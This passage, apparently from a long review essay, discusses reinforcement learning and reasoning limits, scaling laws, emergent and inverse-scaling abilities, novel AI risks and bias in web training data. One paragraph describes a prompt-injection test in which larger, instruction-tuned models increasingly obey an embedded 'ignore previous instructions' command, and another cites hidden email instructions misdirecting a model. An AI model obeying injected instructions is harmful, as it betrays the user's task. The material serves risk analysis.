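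Their experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B fits this account. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, average accuracy on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved no longer were. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successful attempt, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Every attempt at such a problem is wrong, so this training can only make those wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers.

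Chen and colleagues are right that a falling average doesn't rule out new abilities. Their count of newly solvable problems is less convincing. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some problems could have been counted as newly solvable because of luck or a small improvement. Training only on failed problems gave better evidence, because the average itself went up.

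*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends separating three goals that a single reward now combines: keeping rare correct answers, making common ones more reliable and discovering new ones. It attributes most of its own training method's advantage to preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model could already solve.

### Better steps and new solutions

Making a model's existing abilities more reliable may not be very different from giving it new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so anyone testing it would conclude that it can't. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 90 per cent per step, it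 will succeed about once in eight attempts, without having learned any new kind of step.

LeCun's argument about accumulating errors uses the same arithmetic, so the dispute is partly about words. The arithmetic also suggests training models on problems of one length and testing them on longer ones.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what the models had seen. The training text was artificial story problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems in different ranges of difficulty, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was also correct.

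Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the first attempt at problems of 2 to 10 operations but never improved pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. It raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 per cent when the models trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which were just beyond the pretraining range and which the base model could still solve occasionally. The gains extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost never succeeded.

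A base model also needs some exposure to a subject before reinforcement learning can help. In another test, the researchers varied how much of the pretraining text used a second kind of story, always in its simplest form. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to those stories when they made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the text, but succeeded at 1 per cent, even on problems of 20 operations.

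This is the best explanation so far of why other studies disagree. Standard mathematics tests cover material that is common in pretraining text, so there is little left to discover within 256 attempts. But the models had only 100 million parameters and worked only on artificial problems, and nobody knows where the limits of a large commercial model's abilities lie. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, still calls the debate unresolved but describes a similar view as the current consensus. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded what models could solve.

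### What changes inside the model

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined solutions written by a base model with 0.6 billion parameters, and compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. The probabilities were mostly similar. The large differences came early in the solution, often at words that set out a plan. Planning words made up 1.9 per cent of all tokens but 14 per cent of those with the largest differences.

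Shen and colleagues then let the larger model choose the token wherever the two models disagreed strongly, and returned control to the small one after each choice. With about 8 per cent of its tokens replaced, the small model recovered most of the larger one's performance and beat its own post-trained version. They see this as support for the view that base models already have much of the ability to reason. That seems right for carrying out steps. But choosing a good plan is a large part of solving a hard problem, and in a 2,000-token solution a model 13 times the size would choose about 160 of the tokens.

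In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed one model, OLMo-2-1B, through 13 stages of training on school arithmetic. They planted mistakes in its solutions and trained probes to detect them from the network's activations. The probes did about equally well at every stage. Another probe could distinguish early stages from late ones using activations at the final answer, but could barely do so at the steps before it. They conclude that training changed the model's answers but not how it represents mistakes.

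That may be true of this model, but first-attempt accuracy rose only from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, so there was little change to explain. Pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. Bangera and Gupta take this as proof that the knowledge was there all along, although others would count a rise in pass@256 as a new ability. They measured it on 128 problems, so the rise amounts to about three problems, too few to support either interpretation. Their earliest stage was already 200 steps into the training.

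### A task that prediction alone does not teach

Tsilivis and colleagues identify exactly what reinforcement learning contributes in one simple setting. The task is parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A share *p* of the training examples show the parity after each bit, and the rest give only the final answer. The model can learn easily from the long examples, but the short ones are extremely hard to learn from because it would have to find the parity of the whole string in a single step.

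After pretraining, the model imitates this mixture. With probability *p* it writes a long, correct solution, and otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. If it always picks the likeliest token, however, it never writes a long solution unless *p* is above one third. The first token of a long solution is the first bit, and a short guess matches that bit half the time. So among all answers that begin with the first bit, the share that go on is

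$$\frac{p}{p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p},$$

and this is more than half only if *p* is more than a third. Below that, the model writes one token, stops, and does no better than chance.

Now suppose the model trains on its own correct answers. All the long solutions are correct but only half of the guesses are, so the share of long solutions rises from *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*). The odds of a long solution double each round. The table starts with long solutions as 5 per cent of the examples.

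| Rounds of reinforcement learning | Long solutions (%) | Accuracy when sampling (%) | Accuracy with the likeliest token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 52.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 54.8 | 50 |
| 2 | 17.4 | 58.7 | 50 |
| 3 | 29.6 | 64.8 | 50 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 72.9 | 100 |

Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified, linear model and observed the same behaviour in transformers. With strings of 50 bits and *p* = 0.25, the model's answers were still no better than guessing after about ten million pretraining examples, but a short period of reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to 100 per cent. The effect also explains why reasoning models' answers get longer during training, since longer answers are more often right in this setting.

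Reinforcement learning on five-digit multiplication raised models' accuracy from about 0 to 100 per cent when they always chose the most likely token. By that measure, it created the ability. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, and by this measure the ability was already there, because a model that writes a correct solution in one attempt out of ten will almost certainly write one within 256. Both descriptions are accurate. According to the theory, a model's usual answers don't necessarily show everything it learned from prediction.

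The theory assumes that the pretraining text already contains correct worked examples, even if they are rare. When the task used seven-digit numbers and 10 per cent of the examples were worked, the model never learned from them during pretraining, so reinforcement learning had nothing to build on. The theory therefore can't explain how a model might find a method that nobody has written down.

### Tools

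A model uses a tool by writing a command in ordinary tokens. Another program runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. Tsilivis and colleagues cite a finding that even GPT-4 struggled to multiply four-digit numbers without a calculator. With a calculator, the model only has to write the multiplication correctly and copy the result.

Tools such as calculators and search engines return results that the model does not have to predict. These results can add information to the context that the model may never have learned, such as the birthday of somebody its training text never mentions. They can also reveal mistakes, as when a program fails its tests and the model tries again. Tools therefore make errors from missing knowledge or limited computation per token much less serious, provided that the model uses them when needed and gives them suitable queries. The commands a model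 sends to tools can also do harm when nobody has authorised them.

Tools make it harder to say what a score measures, because the score can depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by trying things. A language model plays through a harness, which is software that passes it the state of the game and sends back its moves. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), OpenAI's model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, and switching to one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context raised the score to 99.9 per cent.

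### Recent results and claims of a ceiling

Comparisons with other models should use the standard harness. People can solve all of the benchmark's games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model score was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5*.

Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5 per cent when the set came out in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Astra then solved the only problem that no AI system had yet solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated. The two scores are for different versions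 of the set, because Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections probably raised scores somewhat, but they can hardly explain most of the rise.

Much less is certain about the mathematics that OpenAI published in October 2026. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. OpenAI acknowledges that results without such a proof could contain errors, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). Mathematicians have had little time to examine the manuscripts,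 so it is not yet known how many contain discoveries.

None of these results settles the dispute over new abilities. Larger base models, reinforcement learning, tools and better harnesses all contributed, and developers don't publish enough to separate their effects. Repeating Yue's test would mean sampling the base model behind GPT-6 Astra hundreds of times on each problem, which outsiders can't do.

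The results do count against some predictions of a ceiling. Spärck Jones expected language modelling to level off because it relies on averages, and LeCun's 2023 slide called models that write token by token doomed. In September 2026, LeCun still called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. High scores on mathematics and puzzles can't refute that claim, because it is broader than those tasks. But it doesn't identify a task that these systems will fail, though his argument about long outputs came close to identifying one.

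The 2021 claim that language models succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form is also hard to test on mathematical proofs. The proof checker Lean checks a proof by its form alone, so proving theorems could count as manipulating form. If it does, models could do research mathematics within this limit, and the limit rules out much less than most readers of the 2021 paper would have thought.

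### What to call these systems

Margaret Mitchell, one of the four people who introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot", published an essay in March 2026 titled *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*. She explains that the phrase refers to language models, not the systems developers build from them. It was meant to identify a logical error, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so infer that whatever produces fluent language must be intelligent.

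This distinction works well for tools. When a chatbot multiplies two numbers with a calculator, the system gets the answer by calculation, whatever one thinks of the language model inside it. The distinction is less useful for reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's own parameters. Even without tools, GPT-6 Astra would still have been trained for reward as well as prediction.

Cybernetic Forests' newsletter post *On Flocks* revisits its writer's attempt to extend the "stochastic parrots" metaphor. The writer had proposed "stochastic flocks" for systems in which several copies of a language model direct and check one another, as in a diagram of Claude's coding agents where every box is labelled "Claude". The writer has since stepped back from using the metaphor for such systems, partly because of Mitchell's essay and partly because many listeners stop paying attention when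 they hear "stochastic parrots". The post still defends the criticism behind the phrase, arguing that serious critics' arguments never depended on the systems being useless, so useful code does not resolve their concerns about accountability, labour or waste.

Emily Bender objects to another word, "AI". In an exchange that the post reproduces, she asks which systems the word refers to, and how anyone measures that "AI" is "advancing", given the state of evaluations. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people wrongly use the term as if it named a coherent set of technologies. Her first question is worth asking about any benchmark result. "AI scored 99.9 per cent" and "AI scored 62.7 per cent" are both true of GPT-6 Astra on the same day, and only a description of the whole system explains the difference.

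Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* responds to a dispute between the journalist Kelsey Piper and her readers. Piper had argued that chatbots are more than next-token predictors because they go through further training. Readers replied that this training only adds to a machine that still works by prediction. Alexander answers that prediction doesn't describe how the machine works. He compares AI companies to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next. If that theory is right, people are predictors in much the same sense, yet they can still use procedures such as carrying the one to do arithmetic.

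The same distinction between task and mechanism applies to reward. A model trained to give correct answers need not reach them by sound reasoning.

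## When greater scale makes a risk new and not only larger

Bender and colleagues didn't define the "new kinds of risk" that they expected from growth in training data and reach. The first risk they discuss is energy use. They cite an estimate that training one BERT model takes about as much energy as a flight across America. This kind of harm grows in proportion to the amount of computation, so greater scale can make it very serious without making it a new kind of harm.

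For a risk to be new in kind, something has to change besides the amount. The table gives four tests for such a change.

| Test | A risk is new in kind if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | the harm is absent below some size | A model that can't write working programs can't write a working computer virus. |
| Mechanism | the harm needs a causal path that smaller systems lack | An instruction hidden in an email can misdirect a model only if the model is able to follow instructions. |
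| Dependence | the harm exists only because many people depend on the same system | If all employers screen applicants with one model, a person it wrongly rejects can't find work anywhere. |
| Control | a remedy that worked at small size stops working | One person can check 1,000 documents for private addresses, but not a billion. |

A risk can pass several tests at once. A risk that passes none may still be worse than one that passes all four, if it affects enough people. Size also means different things in different rows. For example, a small model with a hundred million users could create a risk that passes the dependence test, even if the model has no unusual ability.

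Most of the evidence on the threshold test concerns abilities, because a model can't do a harmful task until it has the abilities the task requires.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, its average surprise per token, from the resources that go into training. The best-known one comes from DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which fitted this formula to the results of many training runs:

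$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the entropy of the text. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. The loss is calculated with natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.

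DeepMind's model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94,$$

or about 2.8 bits per token, a perplexity of about 7. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about the same amount of computation, but with four times as many parameters and about a quarter of the data. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.241, or about 1.98. The smaller model should therefore predict text better, and it did so on every part of the text collection that DeepMind used to compare them. Further gains are expensive. Ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data would take about 100 times the computation and lower the predicted loss only to 1.81.

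The formula is less reliable far outside the range of the training runs used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to small runs and tested it on runs that used up to 50 times as much computation. The predictions got worse as the difference in computation grew.

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show what a model can do, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent. It did better in 51 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics, where it scored 32 per cent and Gopher 37. The formula for the loss does not distinguish between subjects such as mathematics and history. Chinchilla's overall score was also higher than people had predicted. On average, 73 competitive forecasters had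 expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4 per cent by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early.

Any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average moves smoothly. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a particular day.

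### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

GPT-3's arithmetic is a standard example of an ability that improves sharply with scale. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8 per cent right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80 per cent.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Typically, scores stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rise well above it. Extending the flat part of the curve would not have predicted the rise.

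Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, bear on the limits of the prediction objective. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that next-token training might be the reason and proposed a model that reads in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, another next-token model, and its 540-billion-parameter version scored above chance where the 62-billion version had not. Since PaLM had the same objective as GPT-3, the objective can't have been what prevented success.

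But the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. On 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored close to chance, while the smaller 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above it. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and a different architecture may explain this. A limit on model size therefore can't guarantee that a harmful ability is absent, because someone may find a way to produce it in a smaller model.

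Wei and colleagues also describe a social change that came with scale. Researchers used to build a separate system for each task, but general-purpose models began to beat some of these systems with only a few examples in the prompt. People with very different needs therefore have a reason to use the same model, which is a condition for the dependence test.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. If an answer counts as correct only when all of its *L* tokens are right, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, LeCun's formula for long outputs gives

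$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L.$$

Here *p* rises with model size. The table applies the formula to ten-token answers from four imaginary models.

| Parameters | Each token right (%) | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 35 | 6.5 | 0.003 |
| 1 billion | 55 | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 billion | 75 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 100 billion | 95 | 0.5 | 59.9 |

Per-token accuracy rises by 20 percentage points with each increase in model size, and the number of wrong tokens falls by two. But on a test of 100 questions, the two smaller models would probably score zero, and the largest would seem to have acquired a new ability.

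Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. When they still required fully correct answers but asked many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They had only four model sizes, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. A gap that wide makes almost any improvement look steep on a graph.

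"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. One score checks whether the output matches the target exactly, and the other checks whether the option the model rated most likely is correct. The researchers also deliberately produced sudden jumps in measured ability in small image networks, by giving credit only when a network recognised every character in a set.

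Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is convincing for arithmetic, but it doesn't cover every case, and they don't claim that it does. They couldn't run PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, because those models were private. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two gradual measures on MMLU and a similar Chinese test, one of which was the probability of the right option. Both measures still began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. This makes the loss more informative than it seemed, but researchers can't know the value until they have seen a model cross it.

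A few thresholds follow from a network's design. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, which depends on the task's difficulty. Scoring the task differently won't help a network with too few layers. This result doesn't show whether the abilities of commercial models depend on such minimums, since those models have many layers and can also write out intermediate steps.

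The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it survives changes in the metric, the selection of test questions and the prompts, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind the ability. The claim that addition emerged in GPT-3 does not survive a change of metric, while the retrieval task has a known mechanism.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under a strict score but gradually under a finer one. For risks, the strict score is often the one that matters. A program for breaking into a computer may fail and do no damage if it is only 90 per cent correct. A harm can therefore appear over a narrow range of model sizes even if the skill behind it grows steadily, though the work of Schaeffer and colleagues casts doubt on the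 claim that nobody could have predicted it.

Their arithmetic also makes it harder to call an ability "absent" in the threshold test. The billion-parameter model in the table gets 0.25 per cent of answers right, which most tests would record as zero. But an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts and check the results has about a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one correct answer. A test of 100 questions can therefore miss an ability that is already dangerous when one success is enough to cause harm.

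### Predicting particular abilities

Predicting when a model will pass a given test has proved difficult, though it should be possible if skills grow smoothly. One reason is that a test score depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option of a multiple-choice question a probability of 30 per cent and the three wrong options 25, 25 and 20, and so answers correctly. A larger model might give the right option 45 per cent and one of the wrong options 50. It would answer incorrectly, even though its loss on the right answer is lower.

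Post-training adds further uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models trained with similar amounts of computation can perform very differently, because post-training often brings out latent abilities, and that noisy metrics and differences between developers' methods frequently break scaling trends. It therefore estimates the upper boundary instead of the average, meaning the score that the best post-trained models reach for a given amount of pretraining. The boundary seems the better target for safety, since a developer needs it to judge whether a harmful ability is within reach. Estimating it still requires a test for that ability.

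Researchers also disagree about what the tests measure. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. If so, the number of examples in a prompt could determine whether a model seems to have an ability. An overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

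### When larger models do worse

Language models get worse at some tasks as they get larger. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023) ran a public contest to find such tasks. They received 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes, but no first or second prizes because no entry met the standard for either. People find most of the winning tasks easy.

One task asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to end it with "fonder". Another task redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, and the largest model in every series did worse than the smallest. These errors fit a pattern McCoy and colleagues found with ciphers, in which models produce likely text instead of the right answer. Here the effect grew with scale because a larger model has learned the familiar phrase better. McKenzie and colleagues trace other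 failures to human mistakes in the training text, misleading examples in the prompt, and an easier task hidden inside the real one.

A trend can reverse as models grow when a task contains a hidden, easier one. For example, a model has to complete "A beagle is not a type of …" with "dog" or "pigeon". The smallest models guess. Larger ones connect beagles with dogs but miss the "not", so they do worse than guessing. A model that also understands the negation should get the question right.

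Several trends reversed at larger scale. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested PaLM, which had used five times as much computation as the largest model in the contest. As models grew, performance fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, and improved throughout on one. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at a logic task on which other models had dropped from about 100 per cent to about zero as they grew. That drop was partly an artefact, because the right answer was always "Yes", so a small model that always said yes got full marks without using logic. However, GPT-4 still did worse than guessing on the quotes.

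TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. Larger versions of GPT-3 were more likely to repeat them, which looked like a direct result of predicting human text. Chinchilla later scored 43.6 per cent without examples in the prompt, compared with 29.5 per cent for Gopher. DeepMind concluded that better modelling of the training text may be enough to improve scores on this test substantially.

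One task, prompt injection, showed the opposite pattern. A model has to capitalise a series of sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. The last sentence is a command to ignore previous instructions and list the Seven Dwarves. The smallest models couldn't do the task at all. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ operations of training computation, by which point models could copy the pattern of the examples. Beyond that, it got worse as models began to obey the inserted command. Models that developers had trained to follow instructions were among the worst performers at large scale.

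Prompt injection is the clearest case here of a new kind of risk. It passes the threshold test, and it passes the mechanism test because the attack works through the model's ability to follow instructions. The models tested are from 2023 or earlier. They were scored by loss, which also gets worse when a model only becomes more confident in an answer it already got wrong, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the scoring.

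Large models still do worse than small ones on some questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 problems out of 1,485 on which models of up to 10 billion parameters scored 66.1 per cent and models of 70 billion or more scored 41.5 per cent. These problems were chosen because small models did better on them, which guarantees a gap, so the share of problems, 7.7 per cent, is more informative than the size of the gap. Some of that share may still be due to chance.

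### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

Ganguli and colleagues argue that the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities is itself a risk. Scaling laws let a company estimate how much a very large training run will reduce a model's loss, which makes the spending easier to justify. They don't predict what the model will be able to do, so the company can be confident enough to build and sell a system without knowing which harms it could cause.

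Unpredictable inputs add to the problem. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, adapted GPT-3 to tell stories, but the model still had all of GPT-3's abilities, and players found ways to make it discuss any topic.

To show how a harmful ability could go unnoticed, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether people arrested in Florida would offend again. They don't think anyone should use language models for this, and nobody had trained these models to do it. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS, a commercial program that had assessed the same people's risk. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

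By their own account, though, this ratio rose smoothly with model size, starting at around 12 billion parameters. Someone testing a series of smaller models could have seen the bias growing. The result was a surprise because nobody had thought to test for it, which supports the objection that the unpredictability comes from how people measure models and not from the models themselves. On this view, the remedy is better testing, with scores that give partial credit, enough questions to detect rare successes, and models of many sizes. Schaeffer drew a reassuring conclusion in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, where he said there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

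The objection correctly explains much of the surprise, but it removes less of the risk than Schaeffer suggests. Better scoring helps only with abilities someone has thought to test, and users can ask a general-purpose model for things its developers never considered. Developers also have to use the tests they have to decide whether to release a model, so a gap in those tests can hurt people whether or not the missed ability grew smoothly.

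Trends can also change direction as models grow, and measuring small models more precisely doesn't reveal where. Testing smaller versions first, a natural and inexpensive precaution, would have misled developers about prompt injection, because performance kept improving until models were large enough to obey the inserted command. The precaution fails at the size where developers need it, so this risk also passes the control test.

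## Risks that grow with the training data

Developers usually enlarge a model and its training data together, but some risks come from the text itself. BERT's 16 gigabytes of training text contain roughly three billion tokens, at about five characters each. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the 570 gigabytes that Bender and colleagues list for GPT-3 cover only its filtered web pages, about 400 billion tokens. Turski et al. (2023) report in *CCpdf* that the collection for Google's multilingual model mT5 contained 6.3 trillion tokens. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, about 3,000 times as many as BERT and 22 times as many as GPT-3's web pages contain. Most developers of the largest closed models publish no figure.

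### Whose language gets in

Bender and colleagues argue that even billions of web pages don't reflect how people in general write and think, because text passes through four stages before a model trains on it, and each stage tends to favour people who are already well represented.

1. **Who is online.** Internet text overrepresents younger people and people in developed countries. OpenAI built GPT-2's dataset from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of Reddit's US users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29.
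2. **Who stays.** Harassment makes large platforms less welcoming to some groups. One researcher documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats, while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up.
3. **What the crawler finds.** Crawlers follow links, so they are less likely to reach blogs that few other sites link to, such as those where older people discuss age discrimination.
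4. **What the filters keep.** For GPT-3, OpenAI kept web pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and the pages linked from Reddit. Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) leaves out every page that contains any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of them concern sex, and some are words that LGBTQ people use about themselves.

Modest losses at each stage can compound into a large one. Suppose a group would write a tenth of all text if everyone had equal access, and its text is half as likely as other people's to get through each of four stages. Its share of the finished dataset would be about 0.7 per cent.

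Dodge and colleagues measured what the word list did to C4, which Google had made from web pages collected in April 2019.

| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After every filter except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| After the word list as well | 365 million | 156 billion |

The word list removed about 8 per cent of the documents but 21 per cent of the tokens. This is probably because a single listed word excludes a page, and longer pages are more likely to contain one. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, the filter removes about 4 per cent of 400-word pages and 33 per cent of 4,000-word pages.

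Only 31 per cent of the excluded documents the researchers sampled belonged to mainly sexual topics. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to get a page removed than mentions of race or ethnicity. The researchers also used a program to estimate each document's dialect, and found that the list had removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English.

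These differences are large, but the word list explains only a small part of the missing African American English. After filtering, 0.07 per cent of C4's documents were in the dialect. Without the word list, the share would have been about 0.11 per cent, judging by the removal rates. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from earlier stages, from people writing differently on web pages than in conversation, or from the dialect program, which was trained on tweets. C4 also drops pages if another program gives them less than a 99 per cent probability of being in English. That filter might remove dialect text too, but the audit did not measure its effect.

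The training data is just as uneven geographically. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3 per cent of the sampled pages. India had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03 per cent as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Websites often use servers abroad, so the true gaps are probably smaller.

Unrepresentative text is an old problem. An n-gram model trained on the *Wall Street Journal* learns the English of financial journalists. Of the four tests of a new kind of risk, the problem passes the control test, because an editor who picks 1,000 documents can notice who is missing, while the people who built C4 had to rely on rules whose effects they couldn't see by reading.

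### Biased text and biased answers

Dodge and colleagues also tried to link bias in C4 to bias in a model's answers. They tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model based on T5, which was pretrained on C4. Each of their 294,000 questions described two people of different ethnicities and asked, for example, which one was a bad driver. The questions didn't contain the answer, so an unbiased model should have shown no preference. "Jewish" was among the groups the model favoured most, and "Arab" was among those it favoured least.

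The training text had a similar slant. In paragraphs of C4 that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2 per cent of the emotionally loaded words were positive, compared with 65.7 per cent for "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera. This is suggestive, but Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show that the text caused the model's bias. Showing that would require at least two models that differ only in their training text.

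The differences between news sites support the reply to Bender and colleagues that developers can reduce bias by choosing their data better, and a bigger collection gives them more to choose from. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for instance, describes an open model with a training schedule designed to represent languages more equally. But a source that is balanced about one group may be unbalanced about another, and Dodge and colleagues doubt that choosing websites could control many biases at once.

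Post-training is a more direct remedy. UnifiedQA had been trained further on questions and answers, but this training wasn't aimed at bias. Developers can train a chatbot to reply that the question gives no reason to think either person drives badly, and it would then do well on a test of this kind. That would be an improvement for users who ask such questions, but it would be weaker evidence of how the chatbot handles tasks where ethnicity is one detail among many, as in Ganguli's test on predicting who would offend again.

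Bender and colleagues give two more reasons to be cautious about low bias scores. Auditors have to know in advance which groups to ask about, and most start from categories in US law, such as race and gender. Their tools can also be biased. Perspective, a program that scores text for toxicity, rated sentences as more toxic when they merely mentioned certain marginalised groups.

### Attitudes that stay in the data

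A dataset also preserves the attitudes of the period its text comes from. A model may therefore keep reproducing older and less inclusive views after society has moved on, a risk Bender and colleagues call "value-lock". They use the Black Lives Matter movement as an example. As it grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and rewrote articles about earlier cases. A model trained before those edits would have learned the earlier accounts. Movements that the media ignore might never enter the data.

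The text in C4 was fairly recent when Google collected it. Dodge and colleagues estimate that 92 per cent of its pages were from the previous decade, although their method could date only about 65 per cent of them. But T5 and later models kept using the same 2019 snapshot.

Bender and colleagues expected that even large companies couldn't afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changing language. That expectation has held up poorly, since developers now release new models several times a year and many chatbots can search the web. But new data do not fully solve the problem, because developers usually add them to the old data. If a dataset contains equal amounts of text about a subject from each of ten years, and people adopt new terms for it at the start of the last year, nine tenths of that text still uses the old terms. A model trained to match the text would mostly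 use the old terms too, unless the context or its post-training led it to do otherwise.

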